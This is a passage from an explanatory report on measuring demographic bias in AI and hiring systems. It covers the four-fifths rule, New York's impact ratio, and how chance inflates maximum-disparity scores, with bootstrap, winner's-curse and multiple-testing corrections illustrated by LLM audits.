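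Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of attributes will contain very few people. Their method also has no natural way to classify a multiracial person, and it requires the auditor to divide a continuous attribute such as age into bands.

### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratio

American employment regulators have used a worst-case ratio since 1978, when four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, now in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), an employer divides the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group by the highest group's rate. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes that group. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is related to the job.

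Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rates for African-American-sounding and White-sounding names can serve as an example:

6.45 / 9.65 = 0.67

That ratio is well below 0.8, although the gap is only 3.2 points. Model A's lowest and highest approval rates are 42% and 52%, a ratio of 0.81, which is just above the threshold even though the gap is 10 points. (The Guidelines don't cover loans, so this compares only the arithmetic.) A fixed ratio allows a larger gap in percentage points when success rates are higher.

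New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation and calls the result the impact ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed rules that required auditors to calculate this ratio for each race or ethnicity and sex category. The law sets no minimum ratio. Employers must publish a figure for every category, so readers can see more than the worst one. However, one unusually high selection rate lowers the ratio for every other category.

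In June 2026, the Justice Department issued the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. Title VII is the main federal law against job discrimination. The lawyers object that the Guidelines can make an employer liable for unequal results without regard to its likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. They cite the city of New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had broken the law by doing so. Whether or not the legal argument is right, the case shows how an organisation can close a gap between groups without making anybody better off.

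The opinion, which does not bind the courts, leaves disparate-impact claims in the statute but reads the statute narrowly. These claims challenge a practice for its unequal results. Under the opinion's reading, an employer would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. A plaintiff would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less.

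The Office of Legal Counsel described the Guidelines as still in effect, but federal agencies have been withdrawing from them:

- In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) announced that it would end investigations of disparate-impact complaints, according to a letter to its chair from Representative Bobby Scott. Two years earlier, in EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), it had discussed how the existing rules might apply to AI selection tools.
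- In July 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring.
- In October 2026, the EEOC sent its own proposed rescission to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review noted that the official agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

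The EEOC's rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines. A parallel text for federal contractors, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June 2026.

Local Law 144 remains in force, but state auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm expects pressure for stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

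Both ratios compare real applicants, whereas a correspondence experiment changes only the demographic cue. If the model rejects an application because the name sounds Black, the gap is direct evidence of different treatment because of race, which Title VII prohibits even under the narrow reading.

### The argument for averages and measures of spread

The case for an average starts from the same concern about harm. If unequal treatment of any group is harmful, the summary should reflect how every group is treated. When the developer in the earlier example raises four of the five disadvantaged religions to 50%, the mean absolute bias falls from 5 points to 1.8 and the standard deviation from 5.3 to 3.2. Both measures correctly show an improvement, while the maximum average bias gets worse. Averages and measures of spread also use all the group means, so an odd result for one group affects them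 less than it affects the maximum.

Averaging also involves hidden choices. The mean absolute bias gives a religion with a thousand followers the same weight as one with a billion, and it counts favourable treatment as heavily as unfavourable treatment. It also depends on which groups and situations the auditor included, as the police-dispatch audit shows.

That audit gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls and asked them to assign one of five priority levels, from no police response to the most urgent. The calls covered 15 scenarios, each in English and Mandarin Chinese. Each model's score is the average absolute difference in mean priority between the two versions of a call.

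In six of the scenarios, violence was already under way, and the models gave almost the same priority to both versions, with an average difference of 0.015 levels. In the other nine, such as a bag left at a subway station, the right priority was open to judgement, and the average difference was 0.207. The overall average of about 0.13 describes neither kind of call, and it would have been lower for the same models if the audit had included more hostage scenarios.

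The averages also merged different patterns of bias:

| Model | Overall | Religious appearance | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.269 | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.221 | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| All eleven models | 0.13 | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.082 |

Claude's score comes mostly from religious appearance, while UI-TARS is as sensitive to race as DeepSeek but barely responds to gender. Mistral Large had the second-lowest overall score, 0.078, yet its score for religious appearance was 0.203, slightly above the average for all eleven models. A police force that chose it for its low overall score could get a model that is worse than average for calls about Muslims.

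The overall scores are similar, at 0.133 for English and 0.128 for Mandarin, because opposite differences in gender and race cancelled out. The gender score was about twice as high in Mandarin (0.154 against 0.079), and the race score was about twice as high in English (0.109 against 0.055).

The direction of the effect varied as well. Across all models, Islamic dress or a Muslim name raised the priority of the abandoned-bag call by 0.385 levels in English, but the same kind of cue lowered the priority of a call about a man standing near a monument by 0.233. The scores don't show this reversal because they drop the sign.

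Ranking the models by maximum difference instead of average would have changed their order. DeepSeek has the highest average, but Claude has the largest single difference in the audit. It gave the monument call in Mandarin a priority two levels lower when the man appeared to be Muslim. Many readers who saw only "maximum difference: 2.0 levels" would assume that Claude had treated him as more of a threat.

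### When average scores don't predict who gets selected

Averaging can also hide a disparity earlier, when the auditor combines the individual scores within a group. Suppose a model scores four applicants from each of two groups. Everyone in group A gets 50. In group B, three applicants get 60 and one gets 20. Both groups average 50, so the gap is zero. But if an employer interviews the three highest scorers, all of them come from group B.

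Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, tested whether the gap in average scores between groups predicts the gap in their selection rates. They had ten open models score résumés for four jobs, as well as essays by English speakers from different countries. Each résumé pool had one candidate from each of eight combinations of race and gender. To measure selection rates, they simulated many rounds of selecting only the top-scoring candidates.

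For essays, the average gap predicted the selection gap well, with a correlation of 0.89. For résumés, the correlation was only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. For example, when Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored applicants for a retail job, white women and white men had nearly equal average scores but different chances of selection. Ranking the ten models' fairness by the average gap often placed more biased models ahead of less biased ones.

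Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ because of how their scores are distributed. The essay scores were fairly balanced around the middle, while most résumé scores were bunched near the top, with a few very low ones. Very low scores pull down a group's average, but they don't affect who comes first, just as the score of 20 in the example doesn't stop group B from getting every interview.

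They recommend the rank-biserial correlation instead. Across all possible pairs of one applicant from each group, it is the share in which the first group's applicant ranks higher minus the share in which that applicant ranks lower. In the example, group B's applicant ranks higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and lower in 4, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in group B's favour. This measure correlated with the selection gap at 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. Some of its advantage is unsurprising, because the simulated employer also selected by rank. The study used résumés that GPT-3.5 had written, and small or medium-sized models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact correlations may not carry over to current hiring tools.

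The failure of the average affects both sides of the argument over summary metrics, because the maximum average bias, the maximum disparity and the mean absolute bias are all calculated from group means. If mean ratings don't predict selection, none of the three metrics will. An auditor can avoid the problem by measuring an outcome closer to the decision, such as whether the applicant made the shortlist. New York's final rules do something similar for tools that score people, by comparing the share of each category that scores above the median. In the example, that share is 75% for group B and zero for group A. When a model simply approves or refuses each application, with no limit on approvals, the group mean is already the approval rate.

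### The case against any single score

Any formula that reduces many group means to one number will give some very different patterns the same score. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for each group whenever possible. They also advise against reporting every available metric. They reviewed 146 papers and found 26 metrics that met their criteria, 22 of which fitted their three general forms. Calculating all of them would mostly give an auditor more chances to find one that makes the model look less biased.

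They suggest choosing the measure to fit the question. To learn how far apart two groups typically are, an auditor should average the gaps over pairs of groups. To learn whether a particular group does worse than the general population or a privileged group, the auditor should compare it with that reference group. A formula that covers all the groups at once, such as the maximum disparity or the standard deviation, can show whether an attribute affects the results at all, but the auditor then needs to look more closely at the groups.

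The auditor next chooses the outcome that best captures the harm. For example, wrongly convicting someone of a minor crime (a false positive) can do lasting damage, so the false positive rate may matter most. The auditor chooses the exact formula last. Czarnowska and colleagues add that an auditor should report every metric chosen this way, whether or not it shows bias. If the auditor also chooses the metrics before seeing any results, nobody can pick one afterwards to favor model A or model B.

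A developer with hundreds of candidate models still needs a single number to sort them. The developer could use it to make a shortlist and then read the full tables for those models. But if the number misses a model's bias, that model may have displaced a better one from the shortlist.

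## Why the largest observed gap overstates the true one

The model in the running example approves 50% of applicants from every group, so its true maximum disparity is zero for gender, race and religion. An audit with 200 responses per group would almost never find a gap of zero, because each observed group mean is the true mean plus a chance error. When the auditor subtracts the lowest group mean from the highest, the equal true means cancel, which leaves the highest error minus the lowest. That difference can't be negative and is rarely zero, so its average over many audits must be positive.

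### The gap that chance alone produces

For two groups, the average gap takes one line to work out. If each group mean has a standard error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of s√2. Chance errors in a mean of 200 responses closely follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the average absolute size of a normal error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap is therefore

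s√2 × √(2/π) = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

For K groups, imagine marking the observed means on a line. The maximum disparity is the length of the stretch from the lowest mark to the highest. A point x lies inside that stretch unless all K means are above it or all K are below it. Measure x in standard errors from the true mean, and let Φ(x) be the probability that any one mean falls below it. The probability that x lies inside the stretch is then 1 − (1 − Φ(x))^K − Φ(x)^K, and adding this up over every point on the line gives the expected length in standard errors:

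d_K = ∫ [1 − (1 − Φ(x))^K − Φ(x)^K] dx

Factories use the same constant to monitor variation between items on a production line, so statistical software includes it. SAS's *D2 Function* gives the formula and cites a 1925 paper by Tippett. According to *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025), exact solutions are known only for two to five values, and beyond that the constant grows roughly with the logarithm of K. The table multiplies the constants from Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* by the running example's standard error of 3.5 points.

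| Attribute | Groups | Constant | Expected maximum disparity | Standard deviation between audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 1.13 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Race | 5 | 2.33 | 8.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Religion | 10 | 3.08 | 10.9 points | 2.8 points |

The model has no demographic bias, so the gaps of 4, 8 and 11 points differ only because the attributes have different numbers of groups. An auditor who saw these gaps would probably still report that the model is worst on religion and best on gender. Single audits will vary around these averages, but the gap for religion would exceed the gap for gender in more than nine audits out of ten.

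Collecting more responses shrinks the expected gap slowly, because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of responses. Four times as many responses halve the expected gap. To reduce the expected gap for religion to the 4 points expected for gender, the auditor would need about 1,490 responses for each religion instead of 200.

The formula assumes normal errors, but it also works well for yes/no outcomes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) studied whether content-moderation systems serve speakers of some languages worse than others. It simulated systems with a true error rate of 10% in every language. With ten languages and 100 test cases in each, the average gap between the best and worst language was 9.2 percentage points, the same as the formula gives (3.08 × 3.0). With 20 languages and 50 cases in each, it was 15.5 points.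 The paper points out that a ranking built from such data will always place some language last, whether or not the system serves its speakers worse.

Readers can check a published gap in the same way. *Position* (2026) compared a model's responses across four demographic groups, with 800 responses for each. The standard error of each group's rate would be at most 1.8 points, which occurs when the rate is 50%. The constant for four groups is 2.06, so chance would produce an average gap of at most 3.6 points if the responses were independent. The paper's largest gap, 6.0 points in how often responses mentioned a title, is well above that. The 4.4-point gap in a combined measure of harm is harder to judge. It would be unremarkable if about half the responses counted as harmful, but about twice the average chance gap if a tenth did. The gap in refusals was 0.125 points, or one response out of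 800.

### The same calculation for maximum average bias

With the mean over groups as the baseline, the maximum average bias M is at least half the maximum disparity D. If u and v are the distances of the highest and lowest groups from that mean, the exact relation is

M = D/2 + abs(u − v)/2

The second term accounts for audits in which one extreme group is further from the mean than the other. In the running example, the expected maximum average bias is about 2 points for gender, 5 for race and 6 for religion. A single maximum taken across all 17 groups would average about 7 points.

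If the auditor uses one of the groups as the baseline, these figures rise to about 4, 7 and 8 points, because the chance error in that group's mean enters every comparison. For example, if Christian applicants are the baseline and the model happens to approve unusually many of them in one audit, every other religion will seem disadvantaged. An auditor who compares every group with a reference group, or with a prompt that has no demographic cue, should collect extra responses for that baseline.

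### When the excess shrinks and when it grows

A large true gap leaves less room for chance to inflate the estimate. With two groups of 200, the expected observed gap changes with the true gap as follows:

| True gap | Expected observed gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 points | 5.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 points | 10.1 points | 0.1 points |

If the true gap is zero, any error in measuring it makes the observed gap larger. With a true gap of 10 points, errors can also narrow the gap, and the two kinds largely balance across audits because chance reverses the order of the groups in only about one audit in 44.

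With more groups, the excess disappears only if both the highest and the lowest group are well separated from the rest. Suppose a model's approval rate is 50% for nine religions and 30% for a tenth. The disfavoured group will almost always have the lowest observed rate, so its sampling errors average out across audits. But the highest observed rate will belong to whichever of the nine tied groups has the largest upward error, and it will be about 5 points too high on average. The expected maximum disparity is therefore about 25 points instead of 20. The maximum average bias has almost no excess in this case because it depends on the disfavoured group's distance from the mean. The true distance is 18 points, and the observed distance also averages about 18.

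Chance can therefore make a fair model and an unfair one look more alike. A model with no demographic bias would have an observed maximum disparity of about 11 points for religion, while this one would have about 25. The observed difference between the models is 14 points, although the true difference is 20.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves a general version of this result. The highest observed mean overestimates the highest true mean on average, unless one particular group with the highest true mean always has the highest observed mean. For a given amount of noise, the overestimate is largest when the groups are identical. The paper also cites earlier proofs that every formula for estimating the highest true mean has estimation bias in some situations, even with only two normally distributed groups, so any correction to a maximum will be wrong in some cases.

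Small groups increase the excess because their means have larger errors. If one of the ten religions in the running example had 20 responses instead of 200, its standard error would be 11 points and the expected maximum disparity would rise from 11 points to about 15. With so little data, that religion would also have the highest or lowest mean in nearly two audits out of three, compared with one in five if all ten religions had the same number of responses.

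### Averages and measures of spread are inflated too

Lum and colleagues showed that the problem is not confined to maxima. For the mean absolute bias, they used Jensen's inequality. It states that for a function whose graph curves upwards or has a V shape, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The absolute value has a V shape. Suppose a group's true average bias is zero and chance moves it to +3 points in half of all audits and −3 in the other half. The average with signs kept is zero, but the average absolute value is 3. If the true average bias were +10, the same errors would give 13 and 7, which still average 10. In symbols, with m̄ for the mean over groups and μ for true values,

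E[abs(mₖ − m̄)] ≥ abs(E[mₖ − m̄]) = abs(μₖ − μ̄)

The inequality is strict whenever chance can reverse the sign. Averaging both sides over all the groups shows that the mean absolute bias is too high on average. A similar argument shows the same for the maximum average bias.

The mean absolute bias, however, is much less sensitive to the number of groups. In the running example, its expected value is 2.0 points for gender, 2.5 for race and 2.7 for religion, compared with 4, 8 and 11 for the maximum disparity. This is a good reason to prefer it when comparing attributes with different numbers of groups.

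Lum and colleagues ran a simulation to test metrics for which the algebra is harder. They divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups and gave the groups true accuracy rates evenly spaced from a lower limit up to 90%. They drew random results 1,000 times for each setting and compared the average value of each metric with its true value. The average was too high for all six metrics, and the excess grew with the number of groups.

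Part of that growth comes from the groups shrinking, since the total stayed at 5,000 people. If every group has a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone gives an average maximum disparity of about 2 points with 5 groups of 1,000, and about 26 points with 150 groups of 33. Lum and colleagues note that the pattern may not hold when group sizes are unequal. An attribute with a few very uneven groups can have a larger excess than one with many equal groups.

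### A correction for the variance

The variance between groups is also too high on average, but its excess has a simple formula. If σₖ is the standard error of group k's mean,

expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ σₖ²

The excess is the average squared standard error, which the auditor can estimate and subtract. In the running example, the squared standard error is 12.5 for every group, so the observed variance averages 12.5 squared points for each attribute, whether it has two groups or ten. Subtracting 12.5 brings that average to the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues credit the correction to the statistician William Cochran, who introduced it in 1954 for a different purpose.

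The corrected variance is often negative when the groups are truly equal. Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice and replace negative values with zero, which makes the result easier to read but puts back a little of the upward error. The correction also depends on good estimates of the standard errors. If the model approved all three applicants in a group, the usual formula would give that group a standard error of zero.

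### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Auditors often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a metric. A computer draws 200 responses at random from each group's 200 observed responses, allowing repeats, and recalculates the metric. It repeats this many times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the method works, about 95% of such intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians call this share the coverage.

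The bootstrap treats the observed group means as the true means. But chance has already spread those means apart, and resampling spreads them further. For religion in the running example, the true variance among the group means is 0, the observed variance averages 12.5, and the variance in the bootstrap samples averages about 25. Subtracting 12.5 from each bootstrap result still leaves the results about 12.5 too high on average.

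Lum and colleagues therefore proposed a "double-corrected" variance, which subtracts the error from both sources. For a rate p* in a bootstrap sample of n people, the amount to subtract is

2p*(1 − p*)/n − p*(1 − p*)/n²

averaged over the groups. For large groups, this is almost exactly twice the ordinary correction. They tested all three versions on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90, and their true rates were either all 80% or spread from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true variance in 1,000 trials.

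| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The uncorrected interval missed the true value every time when the groups were truly equal, and almost as often when they were very unequal. Noise shifts the estimate upward only slightly relative to a large true spread, but with 100 groups the variance is estimated so precisely that the interval is narrow, and even a small shift moves it off the true value.

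Lum and colleagues then applied the method to the Adult income dataset, 48,842 records from a 1994 US census database. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested it on the rest. White people made up 86% of the test records and American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%. The oldest of eight age groups, people over 85, made up only 0.1%, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model identified, the uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have concluded with high confidence that the model's performance differed between groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have served some groups worse than others, because a sample of 15 people over 85, most of whom were probably not high earners, is too small to show much either way.

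### Published intervals around a maximum

The bootstrap fails for maxima for the same reason it fails for the variance. The double correction works for the variance, but an auditor can't simply subtract the same quantity from a maximum. In the running example, the true maximum disparity for religion is zero, but the observed one averages 10.9 points and its bootstrap results average about 15.4 (√2 times as much). The bootstrap interval would be centred above an estimate that is already too high, and it would exclude the true value.

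In simulations with ten languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that the ordinary bootstrap interval never contained a true gap of zero and contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time. Collecting more data does not solve the problem when groups are tied. With 20,000 responses per religion, the average observed gap would fall to 1.1 points and the bootstrap average to 1.5, but the interval would still exclude zero. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a study of how companies pick the best option from an experiment, attributes the problem to a kink in the maximum where two means are equal. The ordinary bootstrap is reliable only for formulas that change smoothly.

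A published bootstrap interval around a maximum disparity is therefore weak evidence that a gap exists, even if its lower limit is well above zero. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) reports bootstrap standard errors for a worst-case fairness score called maxROR. On one dataset, the scores for five methods ranged from 18.4% to 92.5%, with standard errors between 0.5 and 1.5 points. These standard errors measure how much the score varies between resamples, not whether it is too high on average. Upward bias is very unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 18.4% and 92.5%. But two of the methods scored 24.6% and 23.4%, and the standard errors aren't a reliable way to decide which of those is fairer.

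The bootstrap still works for a single group's mean, or for the signed gap between two groups that the auditor chose before seeing the results. If a paper reports each group's mean and number of responses, readers can calculate the gap expected from chance alone.

### What happens on a retest

Suppose an audit of the fair model finds that Hindu applicants have the lowest approval rate, 44.6%, and Buddhist applicants the highest, 55.4%, which are typical extremes for ten groups. If the auditor collects new responses for the same two groups, both will average 50%, and the signed gap between them will average zero. The top group in a noisy ranking tends to score lower when it is measured again, which statisticians call the winner's curse, and the bottom group tends to score higher. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *Inference for Losers*, note that estimates in league tables are biased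 upwards for highly ranked units and downwards for low-ranked ones. The maximum disparity is the highest estimate minus the lowest, so the two biases add up.

A retest reveals the overstatement only if it compares the same two groups and subtracts their scores in the same order. If the auditor instead reruns the whole audit and calculates a new maximum, the gap will again be about 11 points, which looks like a successful replication. The highest and lowest groups will probably be different, but readers can't see this if the report gives only the size of the gap.

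*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) revisits the standard example, JOBSTART, an American job-training programme for people who had dropped out of high school. Researchers had tested it at 13 sites with randomly assigned control groups. Twelve sites showed little effect on earnings, but in San Jose participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than their control groups, a difference that chance could easily explain.

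Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey simulated the original experiment to see how much selecting the best-looking site could distort the results. If the training had no effect anywhere, that site's estimate would be too high more than 99.9% of the time, typically by over $2,750. With more realistic differences between sites, it would still be too high roughly 85% to 90% of the time, and the usual 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 80% of the time.

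They did not conclude that the winner's curse explained the disappointing replication, however. San Jose was so far ahead of the other sites that correcting for selection changed its estimate by at most $3. This correction relies on reconstructed standard errors because the original ones had not survived. The new sites must have differed in some other way, perhaps by lacking San Jose's close links with employers. A gap that shrinks on a retest is therefore not enough to show that selection inflated it.

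The same caution applies to language models. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) retested a published difference of 0.090 rating points between groups and found 0.047, about half. The winner's curse would produce a drop like this, but the retest's 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so it doesn't rule out the original figure.

### Correcting a maximum

The easiest remedy is to report the gap expected by chance beside the observed gap. Sabadin and colleagues recommend estimating the chance gap by permutation. The auditor shuffles the outcomes among the groups, keeping each group's size the same, and recalculates the maximum disparity. The average over many shuffles is the gap to expect from a model that treats all groups alike. This method automatically accounts for unequal group sizes. If the audit reuses prompts, the auditor should keep related responses together when shuffling. The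 auditor then needs a significance test to judge whether the observed gap is too large to attribute to chance.

Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the observed gap exceeds the chance gap. This excess helps compare attributes with different numbers of groups, but it does not estimate the true gap. For the model that approves one religion 20 points less often than the other nine, subtracting the 11 points expected from equal groups would leave about 14 points. The result is below the true 20 because chance inflates a gap this large by less than 11 points.

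Another remedy is to split the data, using half the responses to find the highest and lowest groups and the other half to measure the signed gap between them. In the running example the result averages zero, as it should. But van Hasselt proved that estimates of this kind tend to be too low when the groups differ, because the auditor sometimes picks the wrong groups from the first half. If two groups of 200 have a true gap of 5 points, the first half puts them in the right order only 76% of the time, so the split estimate averages 2.6 points. The ordinary absolute gap averages 5.8, which is closer to the true value. Swapping the two halves and averaging the results, known as cross-fitting, makes the estimate steadier but does not remove the underestimation.

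Andrews and colleagues instead adjust for the selection directly. Given that a group's estimate is the highest, it follows a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. The corrected estimate is the true value that would make the observed estimate the median of this truncated curve. The correction is tiny if the runner-up is far behind, because the cut removes almost nothing. If the runner-up is close, the correction can be large and the confidence interval extremely wide.

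They recommend a hybrid method to limit the width of the intervals. It rules out values implausibly far from the estimate before making the adjustment. They tried it on estimates of which neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas give poor children the best prospects. The selected neighbourhoods appeared to raise a child's adult income by 12.25 percentile points. The hybrid method reduced this to 10.27, with an average interval width of 3.58 points, while the purely conditional method gave 8.19, with an average width of 21.46. An auditor could adapt the hybrid method to maximum disparity by treating each ordered pair of groups as a candidate, giving 90 candidates for ten religions. The calculation would have to account for pairs that share a group.

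The choice also depends on what the auditor wants to know. Berman and colleagues distinguish the value of the truly best option from the true value of the option that happened to win. In an audit, the first corresponds to the model's largest true disparity, and the second to the true gap between the two groups with the largest observed gap. Their simulations compared two options, with 20 to 100 people in each experiment, and no method was best throughout. Cross-fitting had the least estimation bias when the options were equal, and the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed by 0.8 standard deviations. With 50 people per option, that difference is four standard errors, or a gap of 20 points in the running example.

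Querying a language model again costs very little, so auditors, unlike the JOBSTART researchers, can retest the two extreme groups after the main audit. They can collect 1,000 new responses for each group, using the same model version and procedure, and report the signed gap from those responses alone. Its standard error would be about 2.2 points. Because the new responses weren't used to choose the pair, the estimate of its gap needs no correction and an ordinary confidence interval is valid. The new estimate doesn't show whether another pair has a larger true gap, so it belongs beside the full table of group means.

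## Testing whether the largest gap is more than chance

In the earlier audit of the fair model, Buddhist applicants had the highest approval rate, 55.4%, and Hindu applicants the lowest, 44.6%. An ordinary two-group test divides the gap of 10.8 points by its standard error of 5 points and gives a p-value of 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the model treats the two groups alike. Since 0.03 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the auditor would wrongly report significant bias against Hindu applicants.

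The ordinary test assumes that the auditor chose the pair of religions before seeing the results. Here the auditor chose the pair because its gap was the widest of 45. Under the ordinary test, any gap above 9.8 points is significant, but the largest gap among ten religions averages 10.9 points by chance alone. Testing the pair with the widest gap this way would produce a false finding in about 63% of audits instead of the intended 5%.

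In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a related mistake in their earlier draft. They divided the spread of a model's scores across six groups by the difference between two runs of the same prompt, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias. But the expected ratio with no bias is 2.25, because six noisy values spread further apart on average than two.

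The running example has 56 pairs: 1 for gender, 10 for race and 45 for religion. The chance of at least one false finding across the 56 tests is about 75%. It would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁶, or about 94%, if the tests were independent, but pairs share groups. If the Hindu approval rate comes out low by chance, for example, all nine gaps between Hindu applicants and other religions shift together, so false findings cluster in some audits. The average is still 56 × 0.05 = 2.8 false findings per audit, so an audit that has any will typically have several.

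### Correcting for the number of pairs

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a gap is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/45, or 0.0011, which requires a gap of 16.3 points. The correction works however the pairs overlap, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. An auditor who tests only the largest gap still has to count all 45 pairs, because they looked at all 45 to find it.

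Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and can find more gaps, but its limit for the largest gap is the same. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in six models, used Holm's version to test countermeasures. It corrected 72 tests of the models' violence rate as one set and 96 tests of unequal decisions as another. Each set has at most a 5% chance of containing a false finding, so the chance of a false finding across both could be as high as 10%.

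Both methods control the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m. That comparison and all those with smaller p-values are significant. With 45 pairs, a p-value of 0.009 would fail the Bonferroni limit. It would pass Benjamini–Hochberg if nine pairs had p-values of 0.01 or less, because 0.05 × 9/45 = 0.01.

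If the model treats everyone alike, every finding is false, and Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the chance of any finding at 5%. Once some gaps are real, it allows more false findings. An auditor who reports 100 significant gaps should expect up to five to be false, with no way of telling which. Large real gaps also loosen the significance threshold for the others, so an auditor could make a doubtful gap significant by adding comparisons sure to show a difference. A family-wise method is better suited to a claim about a single headline gap.

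### Testing the maximum itself

Bonferroni is slightly too strict because it ignores the overlap between pairs. Tukey's method accounts for this overlap by using the studentized range, which is the highest group mean minus the lowest, divided by the standard error of one group mean. For ten equal groups, the studentized range stays below 4.47 in 95% of audits. Multiplying by the running example's standard error of 3.5 points gives a threshold of 15.8 points.

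| Attribute | Pairs | False findings if the auditor tests the two extremes at 9.8 points | Bonferroni threshold | Tukey threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 5% | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Race | 10 | 29% | 14.0 points | 13.6 points |
| Religion | 45 | 63% | 16.3 points | 15.8 points |

The Buddhist–Hindu gap of 10.8 points is far below the threshold of 15.8. If several pairs exceed the threshold, the auditor can report all of them, with a 5% chance of any false finding within the attribute. The method also gives an interval for each gap, here the observed gap plus or minus 15.8 points. These intervals hold for all 45 pairs at once, so they remain valid for a pair that the auditor picked because its gap was large.

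Tukey's method assumes independent responses and similar standard errors for every group. An auditor can relax these assumptions by simulating the largest gap. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* does this for the demographic parity difference. In the study, each model wrote 100 personas for every group in every scenario, then acted as each persona in a decision such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. For each combination of attribute and scenario, the study simulated groups that all shared the average decision rate of the real groups, and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest simulated rates. A real gap counted as significant if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the simulated gaps.

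This threshold accounts for the number of groups. With 100 personas per group, it would be at most about 17 points for the study's three gender groups and 20 points for its six racial groups. GPT-4o's gaps averaged 55 points, and 11 of the 12 were significant. Chance can't explain results like those in one scenario, where 99 of 100 Asian personas obeyed advice to stay away from a protest while every Black and Native American persona joined it. GPT-3 had 2 significant gaps out of 12, which is much weaker evidence. The paper describes no correction for running 12 tests, and without one, a model with no bias would produce two or more significant gaps by chance about 12% of the time.

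The simulation suits that study because every persona is different. In most correspondence experiments, all the groups share the same prompts, and a permutation test can use this:

1. Make a table with one row per prompt and one column per group. If there are several runs, put their average in each cell.
2. Average each column to get the group means, and subtract the lowest from the highest. This is the observed maximum disparity.
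3. Within each row, shuffle the values among the columns at random. Never move a value to another row.
4. Calculate the maximum disparity of the shuffled table.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose maximum disparity is at least as large as the observed one. Add 1 to that count and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

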